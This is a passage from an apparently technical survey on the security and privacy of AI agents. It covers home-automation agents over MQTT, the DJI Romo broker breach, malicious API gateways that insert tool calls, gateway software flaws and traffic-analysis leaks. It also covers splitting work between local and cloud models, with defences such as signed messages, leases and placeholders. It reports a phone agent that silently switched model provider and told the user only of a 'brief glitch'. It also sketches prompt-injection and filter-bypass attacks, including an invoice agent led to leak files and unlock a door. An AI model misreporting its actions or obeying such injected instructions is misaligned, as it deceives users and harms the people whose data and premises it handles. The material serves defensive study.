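A monitor can't help if it can't reach the agent. When the researchers switched off the phone's Wi-Fi, its agent was unreachable for 35.7 seconds, 33.6 of which were spent restoring the network. In a separate test of 50 disconnections, clients reconnected to the MQTT broker in 9.3 ms on average, so MQTT itself added almost nothing to the delay.

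The phone's backup connection was a USB link meant for software developers. Zhan and colleagues expect switching to mobile data to be faster and treat their figure as an upper bound. During such a gap, nobody can give the agent commands or see its records. If the agent acts just before the connection drops, the record of that action arrives more than half a minute late.

The phone couldn't send new commands to the lights while it was cut off from the broker, but a robot has its own motors and could keep moving. An attacker who can disrupt the Wi-Fi can choose when a device is cut off, so the researchers suggest that agents postpone safety-critical actions while the network is unstable.

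### Did the data stay at home?

Zhan and colleagues report that their local system sent no data outside the private network in normal operation. They recorded the small PC's traffic for ten minutes while it handled 50 MQTT messages, 200 sensor readings and 30 light commands. By comparison, ten operations through OpenAI's cloud service sent 64,981 bytes to three outside addresses.

But all three agents used cloud models, and according to the paper, requests to those models went over the internet. If the PC's agent had called GPT-5.2 during the recording, it would have generated traffic to OpenAI. The zero therefore appears to include device messages but not requests to the model, while the cloud figure includes only requests to a model. The researchers acknowledge that the two workloads don't match.

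Their own definitions also put this home testbed in a different category, the hybrid system, in which local agents operate the devices and a cloud model does the heavy reasoning. *HearthNet* states more clearly that control stays on site while hosted models do the reasoning, and it leaves the switch to local models for future work.

The local design still has a privacy benefit, because sensor readings that no model needs can stay in the home. But anything the agent has to reason about, including the text of an invoice, leaves the home.

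The researchers also tested what happens when a model fails. They sent the phone's agent 109 KB of sensor data, which they say was more than its local model could handle. The agent software then sent the data to a model at Anthropic without telling the user. The agent mentioned only a "brief glitch", and the MQTT traffic looked normal. The researchers discovered the switch when they saw ten lookups of Anthropic's address in the network traffic. The number of packets to and from the phone also rose from 190 to 434.

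The first model was probably not local. The paper lists the phone's agent as using Gemini 3.1 Pro, a cloud model, and the failed request returned a CANCELLED error with code 499. Google Cloud's *Package google.rpc* defines that error as an operation that was cancelled, typically by the caller. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a request to Google's servers was broken off, rather than that a model on the phone ran out of room. If so, the data went from one cloud company to another.

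Either way, the data went to a provider that the user hadn't chosen for the task, and an attacker might be able to cause this by sending the agent a very large input. Nobody had decided in advance what could be sent, as they would have in a planned division of work with a cloud model. Zhan and colleagues recommend blocking the fallback for sensitive data or recording every switch where the user can see it.

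### Architecture or the model?

From these measurements, Zhan and colleagues conclude that an agent's security depends more on how it is deployed than on any defence in the model or its prompt. They compare a well-guarded cloud agent, which still sends out 65 KB of data in each planning cycle, with an unguarded local agent that sends none.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 65 KB is the total for ten operations and the zero leaves out the model's reasoning. The study also excluded prompt injection and tested no model-level defences, so it can't show whether such defences matter more or less than architecture. The choice of model can matter a great deal. In the document tests by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the phone's agent used, followed planted instructions far more often than GPT-5.5.

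Their evidence does support the narrower claim that a model can't fix some weaknesses. However well the Mac mini's model resists manipulation, it can't make the broker reject a forged command that goes straight to a light. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026) similarly accepts that defences against injection help, but argues that a gateway for home or industrial devices also needs a fixed set of permitted actions. Zhan and colleagues themselves write that neither kind of defence is enough alone.

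### The DJI Romo breach

In February 2026, a missing permission check on an MQTT broker exposed thousands of homes. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He used Claude Code to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, then connected with the token identifying him as its owner.

The broker also gave Azdoufal access to other people's vacuums. DroneXL (2026) explains that DJI hadn't limited which topics a logged-in client could read, so a wildcard subscription returned messages from every device. Zhan and colleagues cite the case as an example of compromised credentials, but Azdoufal needed only his own valid token.

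*The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a report republished by Digitpatrox, describes a demonstration that Sean Hollister of The Verge watched. Within nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop had listed about 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages. With only the serial number of a colleague's vacuum, Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room and produce an accurate floor plan of the home. He said he had earlier been able to control other people's vacuums remotely and use their cameras and microphones. DJI had blocked that access by the time of the demonstration.

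DJI had told The Verge half an hour before the demonstration that the problem was solved, but its first update, on 8 February, hadn't reached all its servers. A second followed on 10 February. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that the company had found the flaw itself in late January and saw no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. DJI also pointed out that the vacuums had always encrypted their connections. This encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message on its way to the broker, but it doesn't protect the message if the broker sends it to the wrong customer.

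Owners didn't have to do anything, because the flaw was on DJI's servers. A similar error in the vacuums' own software would have required an update on every device. DroneXL reported that at least one other flaw was still unfixed on 17 February.

According to Sun Media's *大疆機器人吸塵器爆嚴重漏洞* (2026), DJI paid Azdoufal a $30,000 reward. The article also reports that in July the US communications regulator added foreign-made mobile robots above 4.4 pounds to its list of security risks, which makes it harder to get new models approved for sale. Restricting foreign-made robots doesn't ensure that robot makers' servers check permissions, since an American company could make the same mistake.

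The Romo breach matters for agents because they use the same kind of broker, and a broker that exposes cameras can also expose an agent's commands. The breach didn't depend on a language model in the vacuum.

### Signatures, permissions and secure start-up

Per-device permissions would have prevented the DJI breach. With them, the broker would let each vacuum publish only under its own topics and let each owner read only the topics of their own devices. In a home with agents, the broker could let the phone's agent control the lights but not the lock.

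Signed messages address the forgeries that Zhan and colleagues tested. Each agent uses its own secret key to compute a signature from the content of every message. The receiver checks the signature and rejects a message that someone has altered or sent under another agent's name. Each message also needs a number that the sender uses only once, or an attacker could record a valid "unlock" message and send it again later. These methods are well established in other fields, but the researchers didn't find them in the agent software they used and didn't build or test them.

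A signature can't show that a command is a good idea. An agent that follows an injected instruction signs the resulting command with its real key. *HearthNet* therefore adds a separate permission for each change to a device:

1. An agent proposes an action, such as dimming the office lights to 40%.
2. The lead agent checks it against a written policy and the current state of the home.
3. If the action is allowed, the lead agent issues a "lease", a short-lived permission that names the agent, the device, the action and the allowed range.
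4. The program that controls the device rejects any command without a valid lease.

In the tests, the system rejected all five outdated commands and all five attempts with an expired or invalid lease, and it made no false rejections. Validating a lease took less than 0.01 ms in 95% of cases, so the check adds practically no delay. But Zhan and colleagues assumed that agents might crash, not that an attacker might control one. Their tests therefore don't show whether the leases would resist forgery, or what would happen if the lead agent followed an injected instruction. To block the resulting action, the policy has to forbid it regardless of the model's output.

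An attacker who replaces a hub's software can bypass its signature and permission checks. Secure start-up makes replacing the software harder. Permanent code in the chip checks the maker's signature on the first program before running it, and each program then checks the next. If a check fails, the device refuses to start. (Attestation, by contrast, reports to another machine what software the device is running.) The device also has to reject old versions, or an attacker could install a genuine one with a known flaw. Encrypting the hub's storage protects the keys on it if someone removes it, provided the decryption key stays in the chip.

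Robots need physical limits as well. Huq and Reyes give the example of a limiter that keeps a robotic arm from moving too fast. If the limiter is separate from the agent's software, it works even when an attacker controls every command the agent sends.

### The invoice agent on an office hub

If the agent ran on an office hub that also controlled the door lock, the supplier's hidden instruction could make it read the invoices, the camera pictures and the motion records, which show when the office is empty. The agent could send all this out over an unrestricted internet connection, post a false total and unlock the door at night. Signed messages wouldn't stop the unlocking, because the command would come from the real agent. The employee would see a normal reply, and a burglar could take the hub and its log. If the lock required a separate approval from a person, the door would stay shut,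 but the invoices could still leak. If the hub sent its log entries to another computer as events happened, the company would have a better chance of discovering the attack.

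## Local agents that call a cloud model

In the most common hybrid setup, the harness, files and tools are local, but every decision comes from a model accessed through a provider's API. Codex and Claude Code normally work this way, as did the home agents that Zhan and colleagues tested. A sandbox on the user's machine limits what the agent's commands can do there, but it doesn't protect the connection to the model, which carries the user's data to the provider and instructions back to the agent.

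### What crosses the link

For *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model*, 0xkato connected Codex to a local server that saved each request and returned prepared replies. A 16-character prompt produced a 42,980-byte request, nearly all of it Codex's own instructions and tool descriptions. The table combines these saved requests with Bolin's description of the replies.

| Direction | What crosses |
|---|---|
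| To the provider, from the first request | The user's key, standing instructions, tool descriptions, the path of the working folder, the project's instruction files, the names of installed skills, the user's request |
| To the provider, as the work goes on | The contents of files the agent opens, the output of its commands, attached images, the model's earlier replies |
| Back to the harness | Messages for the user, tool calls with their arguments, summaries of the model's reasoning, and an encrypted copy of the reasoning for the harness to return with the next request |

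Codex sent the contents of files only after opening them. These included a dummy password file, which a command had read, and files that the project had told Git to ignore. Developers often use Git's ignore list to keep secrets out of a shared project, but the list doesn't stop an agent from sending those secrets to the model provider.

### How the traffic grows

Codex sends the full conversation with every request, so the amount of data grows faster than the number of steps. If the first request holds b kilobytes and each step adds s, then T requests hold b, b + s, b + 2s and so on, for a total of

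Tb + sT(T − 1)/2.

With b = 8, s = 4 and T = 20, the total is 160 + 760 = 920 KB. The last request alone contains all the distinct content, which is 8 + 19 × 4 = 84 KB.

Codex's real requests start larger and can grow more slowly. In a small bug fix that 0xkato recorded, the first request was 44.2 KB and each step added about 0.9 KB. The ten requests totaled 483 KB but contained only about 52 KB of distinct content. At those rates, the repeated history would add up to more data than the repeated first request only after about 100 steps. A 200-step session would send about 27 MB to convey 225 KB of distinct content. Real sessions probably grow faster, because 0xkato's prepared replies contained no reasoning, and a single long log file added 41 KB even after Codex shortened it.

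An office connection can easily carry 27 MB. The repetition matters more for confidentiality than for bandwidth, because anyone who obtains one request from late in the session gets nearly the whole session.

Prompt caching reduces the cost of this repetition but not the traffic, because the harness still sends all 920 KB. The provider keeps the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them if the next prompt begins in exactly the same way. Vaughan (2026), in *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI*, puts the saving at up to 90% of input costs.

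To send less, the harness needs an interface that keeps the history on the server. OpenAI's has an option that lets the harness identify the previous response and send only what is new, so the requests in the example would total about 84 KB. But the provider then has to store the conversation. According to Bolin, Codex doesn't use this option, partly because it conflicts with the zero-retention terms that some customers have chosen. *OpenAI Shows How WebSockets Cut Agent API Overhead in Codex* describes a newer approach that keeps a connection open between steps and ties a cache to it. Such a cache could hold the history only while the agent is working.

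Condensing a long history shortens later requests, but the provider has already received the original.

### Gateways that rewrite replies

The local harness carries out the tool calls in the cloud model's replies, so an attacker who can alter a reply on its way to the harness can issue commands to the agent. The model's resistance to prompt injection doesn't prevent this, because the attacker adds the malicious command after the model has replied.

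Many agents reach their model through a gateway, or router, which offers many providers' models through one address and one key. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the gateway checks the customer's key, picks one of its own provider accounts, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. Encryption protects the connections to and from the gateway, but every prompt, reply and tool result is readable text inside it.

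Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 gateways, including 28 they bought access to through online shops and 400 free ones they collected from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the method. A sandboxed coding agent connected through each gateway and carried out every tool call that came back, while the researchers watched for harmful effects. They also passed planted keys through the gateways to see whether anyone used them.

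| Behaviour | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Led to theft from a planted cryptocurrency account | 0 | 1 |

Two of the free gateways hid their tampering. One altered nothing until it had handled 50 requests. The other acted only when the agent appeared to be running without approval prompts on a project written in Rust or Go. A customer who tried either one briefly would probably have found nothing wrong, and the researchers may have missed other gateways like them.

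About 2% of the gateways inserted malicious code, but this rate applies to a particular market, since most of the sample came from Chinese-language shops and communities and excluded gateways that companies run for their own staff. Only 28 of the gateways were paid, and one of those was malicious, so the sample is too small to show whether paying makes a customer safer.

An honest reseller's gateway may pass requests to a dishonest reseller's, since resellers often buy access from other resellers and the customer sees only the first. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured gateways as decoys, and strangers soon began sending traffic through them. The traffic included 440 Codex sessions that exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running tool calls without asking for approval.

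In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle altered replies, using 400 malicious samples and four methods of inserting them. The crudest method replaced the whole reply with a malicious tool call, and subtler ones also rewrote the explanation to match the call. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode resisted none of the attacks without added protection. A list of permitted actions and a review by a second model each helped only partly.

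Liu and colleagues had similar results with a strict filter that blocked downloads from unlisted websites and installations of unlisted packages. It stopped all 1,000 of their attack samples and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. An attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time, for example by hosting the harmful file on a permitted website.

Providers could sign each tool call so that the harness could reject any call altered in transit. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that does this. A signature wouldn't stop a gateway from copying the invoices and keys that pass through it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running gateways in protected hardware with attestation, which could address both tampering and copying if the attested software is trustworthy.

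A gateway can also supply a different model from the one it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three unofficial resellers and found signs that some of their services did this. A company that chose a model because it resists planted instructions might unknowingly get one that resists them much less.

### Flaws in gateway software

A company can avoid unknown operators by running its own gateway, but it then stores the keys for all its providers in one program. LiteLLM, the most popular open-source gateway, had several serious security problems in 2026.

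| When in 2026 | Problem | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| March | Two official releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, contained malware | Credentials, and a way back into the machine |
| April | A flaw in how the gateway checked customers' keys (CVE-2026-42208) | The contents of its database, and possibly the ability to change them |
| June | A flaw that let attackers run commands (CVE-2026-42271) | Control of the gateway and its keys, without a login if combined with another flaw |
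| August | A flaw that let any logged-in user redirect requests (CVE-2026-84377) | The company's provider keys |

Openwall (2026) traces the March releases to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. That compromise exposed a token that the attackers could use to publish new versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that nobody had altered the project's main source code, so a developer who inspected it would have found nothing suspicious.

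Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (2026) reports that attackers exploited the April flaw within days of its publication. Attackers were also using the June flaw, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, but nobody had said who they were or whether they had succeeded (The Hacker News, 2026). Version 1.83.7 fixed the June flaw, and according to Crosley, versions 1.97.0 and later also include the August fix.

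### Redirected addresses

If attackers can change the address where the harness sends its requests, they don't need anyone to choose their gateway. *Caught in the Hook*, by Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point, explains how a redirected address caused the Claude Code flaw that let untrusted projects collect Anthropic keys. A project's settings file could set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the address of the model, and Claude Code sent its first requests there, each with the developer's key in readable form.

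The stolen key could give a thief more than model time, because any member's key in a shared Anthropic workspace gives access to files that colleagues have uploaded. The researchers got round a restriction on downloading these files, and a thief could also delete them or add new ones. An added file with a hidden instruction might later reach a colleague's agent.

Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later. Claude Code now makes no requests until the user agrees to trust the project. As Donenfeld and Vanunu describe it, the fix only delays the requests, so a user who trusts a malicious project may still connect to the attacker's server. That server could then send tool calls as well as collect keys. A company can reduce the risk by specifying the model's address in settings that projects can't override and blocking other model addresses at its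 firewall.

### What an eavesdropper can infer

Someone who can only watch the encrypted connection, such as an internet provider or a café's Wi-Fi operator, can't read or change the messages but can see when each one passes and how large it is. Models usually send a reply in small pieces as they generate it, and encryption adds roughly the same number of bytes to every piece, so the sizes of the pieces and the pauses between them partly reflect the text.

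McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this pattern reveals the topic of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each to 28 models up to 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timings of the replies and tested them on versions of the question that were not in the training data.

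For 17 of the 28 models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of target conversations found). McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, an eavesdropper could still find at least a fifth of those conversations with 100% precision for 17 models.

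The 100% precision figure is uncertain. The paper's percentages are consistent with a test on about 2,300 unrelated questions, where a single false alarm would cut precision to 10.5% even if the classifier found half the targets. With no false alarms in 2,300 questions, the true rate could still be 1 in 800. At that rate, an eavesdropper would get about 13 false alarms for every 10,000 unrelated conversations, and at most one correct alarm. McDonald and Bar Or describe their precision figures as extrapolations and advise caution.

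Providers responded before publication. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a reply, and iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports that Mistral and xAI have also deployed defences. The study measured three kinds of protection, each on a version of GPT-4o mini:

| Protection | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
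| Adding random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Mixing in fake pieces | 98.1% | 93.3% |

McDonald and Bar Or judge that random text probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, even though these reductions look small. Their other results support this. Microsoft's unprotected GPT-4o mini scored 93.4% in the main test, but in the one-in-10,000 estimate, an eavesdropper trying to find a tenth of the targets would have had only 2.3% precision.

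Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots, because they pause for tools and send files. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identified which of 50 online agents a person was using with 86.7% accuracy. From the mix of agents that 49 volunteers preferred, they correctly narrowed a volunteer's occupation to three of 12 groups 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. However, they observed the connection between a user and an online agent, which doesn't exist when the agent runs locally.

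In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used the traffic between agents and their model to identify which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing. Their identifications were up to 90.7% accurate. Real traffic would be harder to classify, because they ran the models themselves, without the providers' protections, and assumed that the eavesdropper already had examples of every task and could tell where each one began and ended.

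The protections that OpenAI and Microsoft added cover replies, but a harness's requests can also leak information. If the harness sends the full history each time without padding or compressing it, the difference in size between consecutive requests shows roughly how much the last step added. An eavesdropper might be able to tell that the invoice agent had just read a large file, but not what was in it, so this leak is far less of a danger to the invoices than a dishonest gateway.

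### Private Cloud Compute and Private AI Compute

Encryption on the network doesn't keep the provider from reading a request. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute are meant to do this for requests that phones send to the companies' own models. In the design that Apple published in 2024, a request goes like this:

1. The phone obtains attestation from Apple's servers and checks that their software appears in a public log, which Apple can add to but can't secretly rewrite.
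2. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.
3. The request travels through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
4. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted reply and deletes the data. It offers administrators no remote login, and it discards its storage key at every restart, so leftover data becomes unreadable.

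Apple also publishes the server software so that outside researchers can inspect it. Google's version, announced in November 2025, similarly combines attestation, encryption and relays, on servers with Google's own AI chips. The security company NCC Group reviewed it and found a timing weakness in the relay that could, under some conditions, be used to link a request to a user. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once. NCC Group concluded that the design strongly limited access to users' data unless Google as an organisation decided to obtain it.

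Users still have to trust the company to some extent, because it designs the chips that authenticate the servers and writes the phone software that checks them. The public log helps only if researchers study the software listed in it, and they can miss a flaw. People with physical access to a server may also be able to attack its hardware.

These systems protect the confidentiality of a request but not the agent's actions. A harness that calls an ordinary model interface lacks this protection and has to rely on the provider's promises.

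### Retention and outages

Those promises cover how long the provider keeps each request. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for developers allowed it to keep requests and replies for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers could choose zero data retention. Bolin explains that Codex still works for them because the harness holds the encrypted reasoning and returns it with each request, while OpenAI stores the decryption key but not the data.

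A court order can override a provider's retention terms. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve data that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order remained in force until September. It didn't affect customers with zero retention, since OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. Retention terms also depend on the account, so an employee who runs the invoice agent with a personal subscription sends company data under consumer terms. The provider's terms don't cover a gateway, which may have its own terms or none.

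When the model provider is unreachable, the local files and tools still work, but the agent can't decide what to do next. The cause may be an outage at the provider, a suspended account or a failure at a company that carries traffic between the two. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude for several hours.

An agent that stops between two steps usually does no harm, but restarting it can. Suppose the invoice agent posts the sum, but the connection fails before the model receives confirmation. A new session might post the sum again. The accounting system can prevent this by requiring a reference number for each month's total and rejecting a second entry with the same number.

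Because Codex keeps the history locally, it can resume after an outage. Moving to another provider is harder, since only OpenAI can decrypt the stored reasoning and the encrypted summaries that replace long histories. The new provider would also receive the rest of the session, including any invoices in it. If the harness switches providers automatically, as the phone's agent did in Zhan and colleagues' test, an attacker who can block one provider's address can move the agent to another, whose model may be easier to manipulate. For confidential work, it's safer for the agent to stop unless somebody has approved the second provider in advance.

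### The invoice agent with a cloud model

Suppose the agent runs in a sandbox on an office computer and can connect only to its model provider and the accounting system. The supplier's hidden instruction is sent to the provider with the invoice text, and if the model follows it, the model returns a tool call. That call could make the agent read every file in the sandbox, alter the invoices if the folder is writable, and post a false total. An upload to the outside address would fail. But a script could try to store the invoices in the supplier's own account with the same provider, using a key hidden in the invoice, and a filter that checks only the address would allow it. A proxy that accepts only the company's key would block it. The employee would see a normal reply. The provider might have a copy of the instruction and the tool call that the attacker couldn't alter, but the company would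 have to suspect something and request the copy before the provider deleted it. With zero data retention, the provider wouldn't keep one.

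## Dividing the work between a local and a cloud model

An agent that relies on a cloud model for every decision sends the provider everything it reads. To limit this, the harness can use a small model on the device for most of the work and call a cloud model only for the difficult parts. The local model is cheap to run, avoids the cloud model's per-call charge, and keeps its data on the device, but it is less capable and fails at many long tasks. How much data leaves the device depends on how the harness divides the work, and an attacker may be able to influence that division.

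### Four ways to share a task

*Empowering Edge Agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four arrangements using EC2-Bench, a benchmark published in October. Two of the arrangements use a router, which here means a small program that picks a model, not a gateway that resells access to one.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the cloud model does | What the cloud model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
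| Choice once per task | A router, from the user's request | The whole task or none of it | Everything the agent reads, or nothing |
| Choice at every step | A router, from how uncertain the local model is | The steps the router sends it | The history up to each of those steps |
| Handover | The local model | The next step, whenever the local model asks | The history up to each handover |
| Advice | The local model | Gives plans or corrections, while the local model still chooses every action | The history up to each question |

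The per-step router measures uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability that the local model gives to each possible next token. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it is split evenly between two tokens. If the entropy is above a set threshold, the cloud model handles the step.

Asking the cloud model only for advice limits what it does but doesn't limit the data it receives. Each call contains the user's request and the agent's history, including earlier tool calls and their results, and Huang and colleagues removed none of this. Suppose the invoice agent has read 30 invoices and asks the cloud model how to convert one amount from Swiss francs. The call contains the text of all 30 invoices, even though the question concerns only one.

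### Scores and exposure in EC2-Bench

EC2-Bench has 128 tasks, such as finding customers nobody has contacted for a month and drafting e-mails to them. Huang and colleagues left out tasks that the local and cloud models both solved consistently or that neither could do. The differences between arrangements are therefore probably larger than they would be in everyday work.

In 100 of the tasks, the files and applications contain a total of 3,385 marked sensitive items, including phone numbers, access keys and business plans. Some were already there, and a language model invented and inserted the rest. Privacy exposure is the share of these items that reach the cloud model at any point in the task, even as paraphrases. If 10 of a task's 40 marked items appear in requests to the cloud, exposure is 25%, however often each one appears. Another language model checked which items were exposed, and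 its judgments closely matched those of human reviewers on 200 sample cases.

The table shows results for two local models, with GLM-5.3 as the cloud model. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, represents what a well-equipped device can run today. Qwen3.7-Plus, whose size is not public, stands in for a future local model. Scores are out of 100 and are averaged over three runs of each task.

| Arrangement | Score, 9B | Cloud cost, 9B | Exposure, 9B | Score, Plus | Cloud cost, Plus | Exposure, Plus |
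|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 39.1 | None | 0% | 71.3 | None | 0% |
| Choice once per task | 43.6 | $9.33 | 12.6% | 73.2 | $14.03 | 12.5% |
| Choice at every step | 52.7 | $6.07 | 27.5% | 73.8 | $5.28 | 53.2% |
| Handover | 52.9 | $3.01 | 16.5% | 74.2 | $4.03 | 43.4% |
| Advice | 60.5 | $8.73 | 45.5% | 76.8 | $6.80 | 78.7% |
| Cloud model only | 82.7 | $56.42 | 87.0% | 82.7 | $56.42 | 87.0% |

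As the local model improves, the choice of arrangement matters less for the score but no less for privacy. With the weakest local model, which has 2 billion parameters, the best and worst arrangements scored 25.2 points apart. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the gap was 3.7 points, which could be partly due to chance, but exposure still ranged from 12.5% to 78.7%. Repeating the test with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the cloud model gave the same pattern.

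The scores converge because a strong local model can do most steps itself, so it matters less which model does the rest. Exposure still differs because it depends on what the history contains when the agent calls the cloud, and a single late call can reveal nearly everything. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the advice arrangement cost 12% as much as using the cloud model for everything but exposed 90% as many items, so a low cloud bill doesn't mean that little data has left the device.

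Exposure can rise as the local model improves. In the handover arrangement, exposure was 2.7% with the 2-billion-parameter model and 43.4% with Qwen3.7-Plus. The weak model seldom called the cloud model, and when it did, its timing was little better than random. The instructions also encouraged the local model to call the cloud model before marking a task complete, when the history is longest. A stronger model probably follows that instruction more reliably.

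When the router chose between the local and cloud models once per task, about 12.5% of items were exposed whichever local model was used, because the router looks only at the request. This average is misleading for any one user. If the cloud model sees about 87% of the items in the tasks it receives, then roughly one task in seven goes to the cloud. A company whose invoice task is sent there exposes almost all the items in it, while a company whose task stays local exposes none.

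If the local model is as strong as Qwen3.7-Plus, adding a cloud model raises the score by at most 5.5 points. Reliability improves more, with the local model succeeding in all three runs on 53% of tasks alone and 67% when it could ask for advice. Whether these gains justify exposing most of the sensitive items depends on the data.

### Placeholders instead of values

The cloud model doesn't always need the actual values to plan a task. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PAAC*, describe a system, published in May, that sends it placeholders instead. In their example, Alice has $1,234.00 in the bank, pays $1,000.00 in rent and wants to know what remains:

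1. A small model on the device reads the question and the user's privacy policy, which is a checklist of what to hide. It proposes replacing the first amount with BALANCE and the second with RENT.
2. An ordinary program checks that putting the amounts back would reproduce the original question. It then records the pairs in a table on the device and makes the replacements. The program can add entries to this table later but never changes or removes them.
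3. The cloud model receives the question with the placeholders and returns the action subtract(BALANCE, RENT).
4. The program looks up the real amounts and runs the tool, which returns 234.00.
5. The local model checks the result and condenses it into short findings. The system hides any private values in these too before sending them to the cloud model, which plans the next step.
6. The work ends when both models judge it complete, or after ten steps. The local model writes the answer with the real values.

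Placeholders work better here than false numbers. If the system sent false values of $1,500 and $980, the cloud model might subtract them itself and return $520, which no table could convert to the right answer. The model can't calculate with the word BALANCE, so it has to request a tool.

Yuan and colleagues compared PAAC with two earlier systems, PAPILLON and PRISM (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which they adapted for agents. In PAPILLON, a local model rewrites the whole request without the private details. PRISM estimates on the device how sensitive a request is, then answers it locally, sends it to the cloud, or sends the cloud a version in which it has randomly swapped sensitive words.

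PAAC's average accuracy was 15 to 36% higher than that of earlier device–cloud systems, and its leakage was 2 to 6 times lower. The table gives accuracy and leakage under the strictest privacy policy. The tests used 50 airline and 115 retail customer-service tasks and 20 general research questions, with Qwen3-4B running on the device and Gemini 3 Flash in the cloud.

| System | Airline | Retail | Research questions |
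|---|---|---|---|
| PAAC | 64.0%, leaks 15.7% | 58.5%, leaks 16.2% | 31.7%, leaks 20.0% |
| PAPILLON | 54.7%, leaks 94.4% | 39.8%, leaks 95.5% | 35.0%, leaks 86.7% |
| PRISM | 48.0%, leaks 56.4% | 10.5%, leaks 55.3% | 16.7%, leaks 47.0% |
| Cloud model with standard masking rules | 66.7%, leaks 49.9% | 28.4%, leaks 51.5% | 23.3%, leaks 15.1% |

There are too few research questions to conclude much from them, and a version of PAAC that plans several steps in parallel scored 60.0% on them. Hiding values also lowers accuracy. With no privacy policy, PAAC scored 84.7% on the airline tasks and 89.8% on the retail tasks. On a recent Apple computer, the local model's work added 17 to 47 seconds per task.

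Leakage here is the share of private items in the user's request that still appear word for word in the text sent to the cloud. This measure is narrower than exposure in EC2-Bench. It leaves out paraphrases and values that first appear in a tool's output, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable. For the invoice agent, nearly all the private data would arrive through a tool, so this measure wouldn't count it.

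### What PAAC leaves unprotected

PAAC can hide only what the local model recognises as private. If the model finds a share r of the private items, at least 1 − r of them leak, however well the program replaces the ones found. In a separate test on 1,000 texts with marked personal data, PAAC leaked 9.7% of the marked values, the lowest rate of any method tested, but it leaked 23.4% of passwords and other credentials.

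The remaining text can also identify someone. Zhan, Shen and colleagues give an example with two records. In one, a person whose name is hidden walks a black dog after dinner. The other gives the time when the owner of the black dog puts out rubbish. Anyone who has both records can connect them. The placeholders also reveal whether a hidden number is a balance or a rent, and PAAC leaves this visible because the cloud model needs it.

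PAAC assumes that the cloud provider is "honest-but-curious", meaning it follows the procedure but may try to work out the hidden values. The design doesn't cover a provider, or a gateway between it and the device, that returns harmful actions. The device puts the real values into whatever action comes back and runs it, and the local model checks only the result. If the action sends BALANCE to an attacker's address, the attacker receives $1,234.00, even though the number was hidden from the cloud.

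Yuan and colleagues tested injected instructions in a tool's output. Some told the local model to stop hiding values, and others told it to copy private values into its findings. Leakage to the cloud was at most 0.2%. The most effective text imitated PAAC's own prompts. In a test with people's names, the local model rejected only 15.7% of these instructions, but the program hid the names in the remaining cases. The names were in the original question, so they had entered the table before the model read any injected text, and a model that follows the injected instructions can't remove them.

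That result is reassuring for values in the question, which most of the injected texts targeted. It is less reassuring for an invoice that the agent opens later, because the invoice's contents aren't in the table yet and a deceived model might not propose hiding them. The test also measured only leaks to the cloud provider, not whether an injected instruction could make the system send data to someone else, as the supplier wants.

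*Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead splits one model between the device and the cloud. The cloud receives arrays of numbers rather than text, but there is no formal guarantee of privacy. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of voice agents on local devices, cites studies showing that the input can be reconstructed from such intermediate data.

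### Attacks on the choice of model

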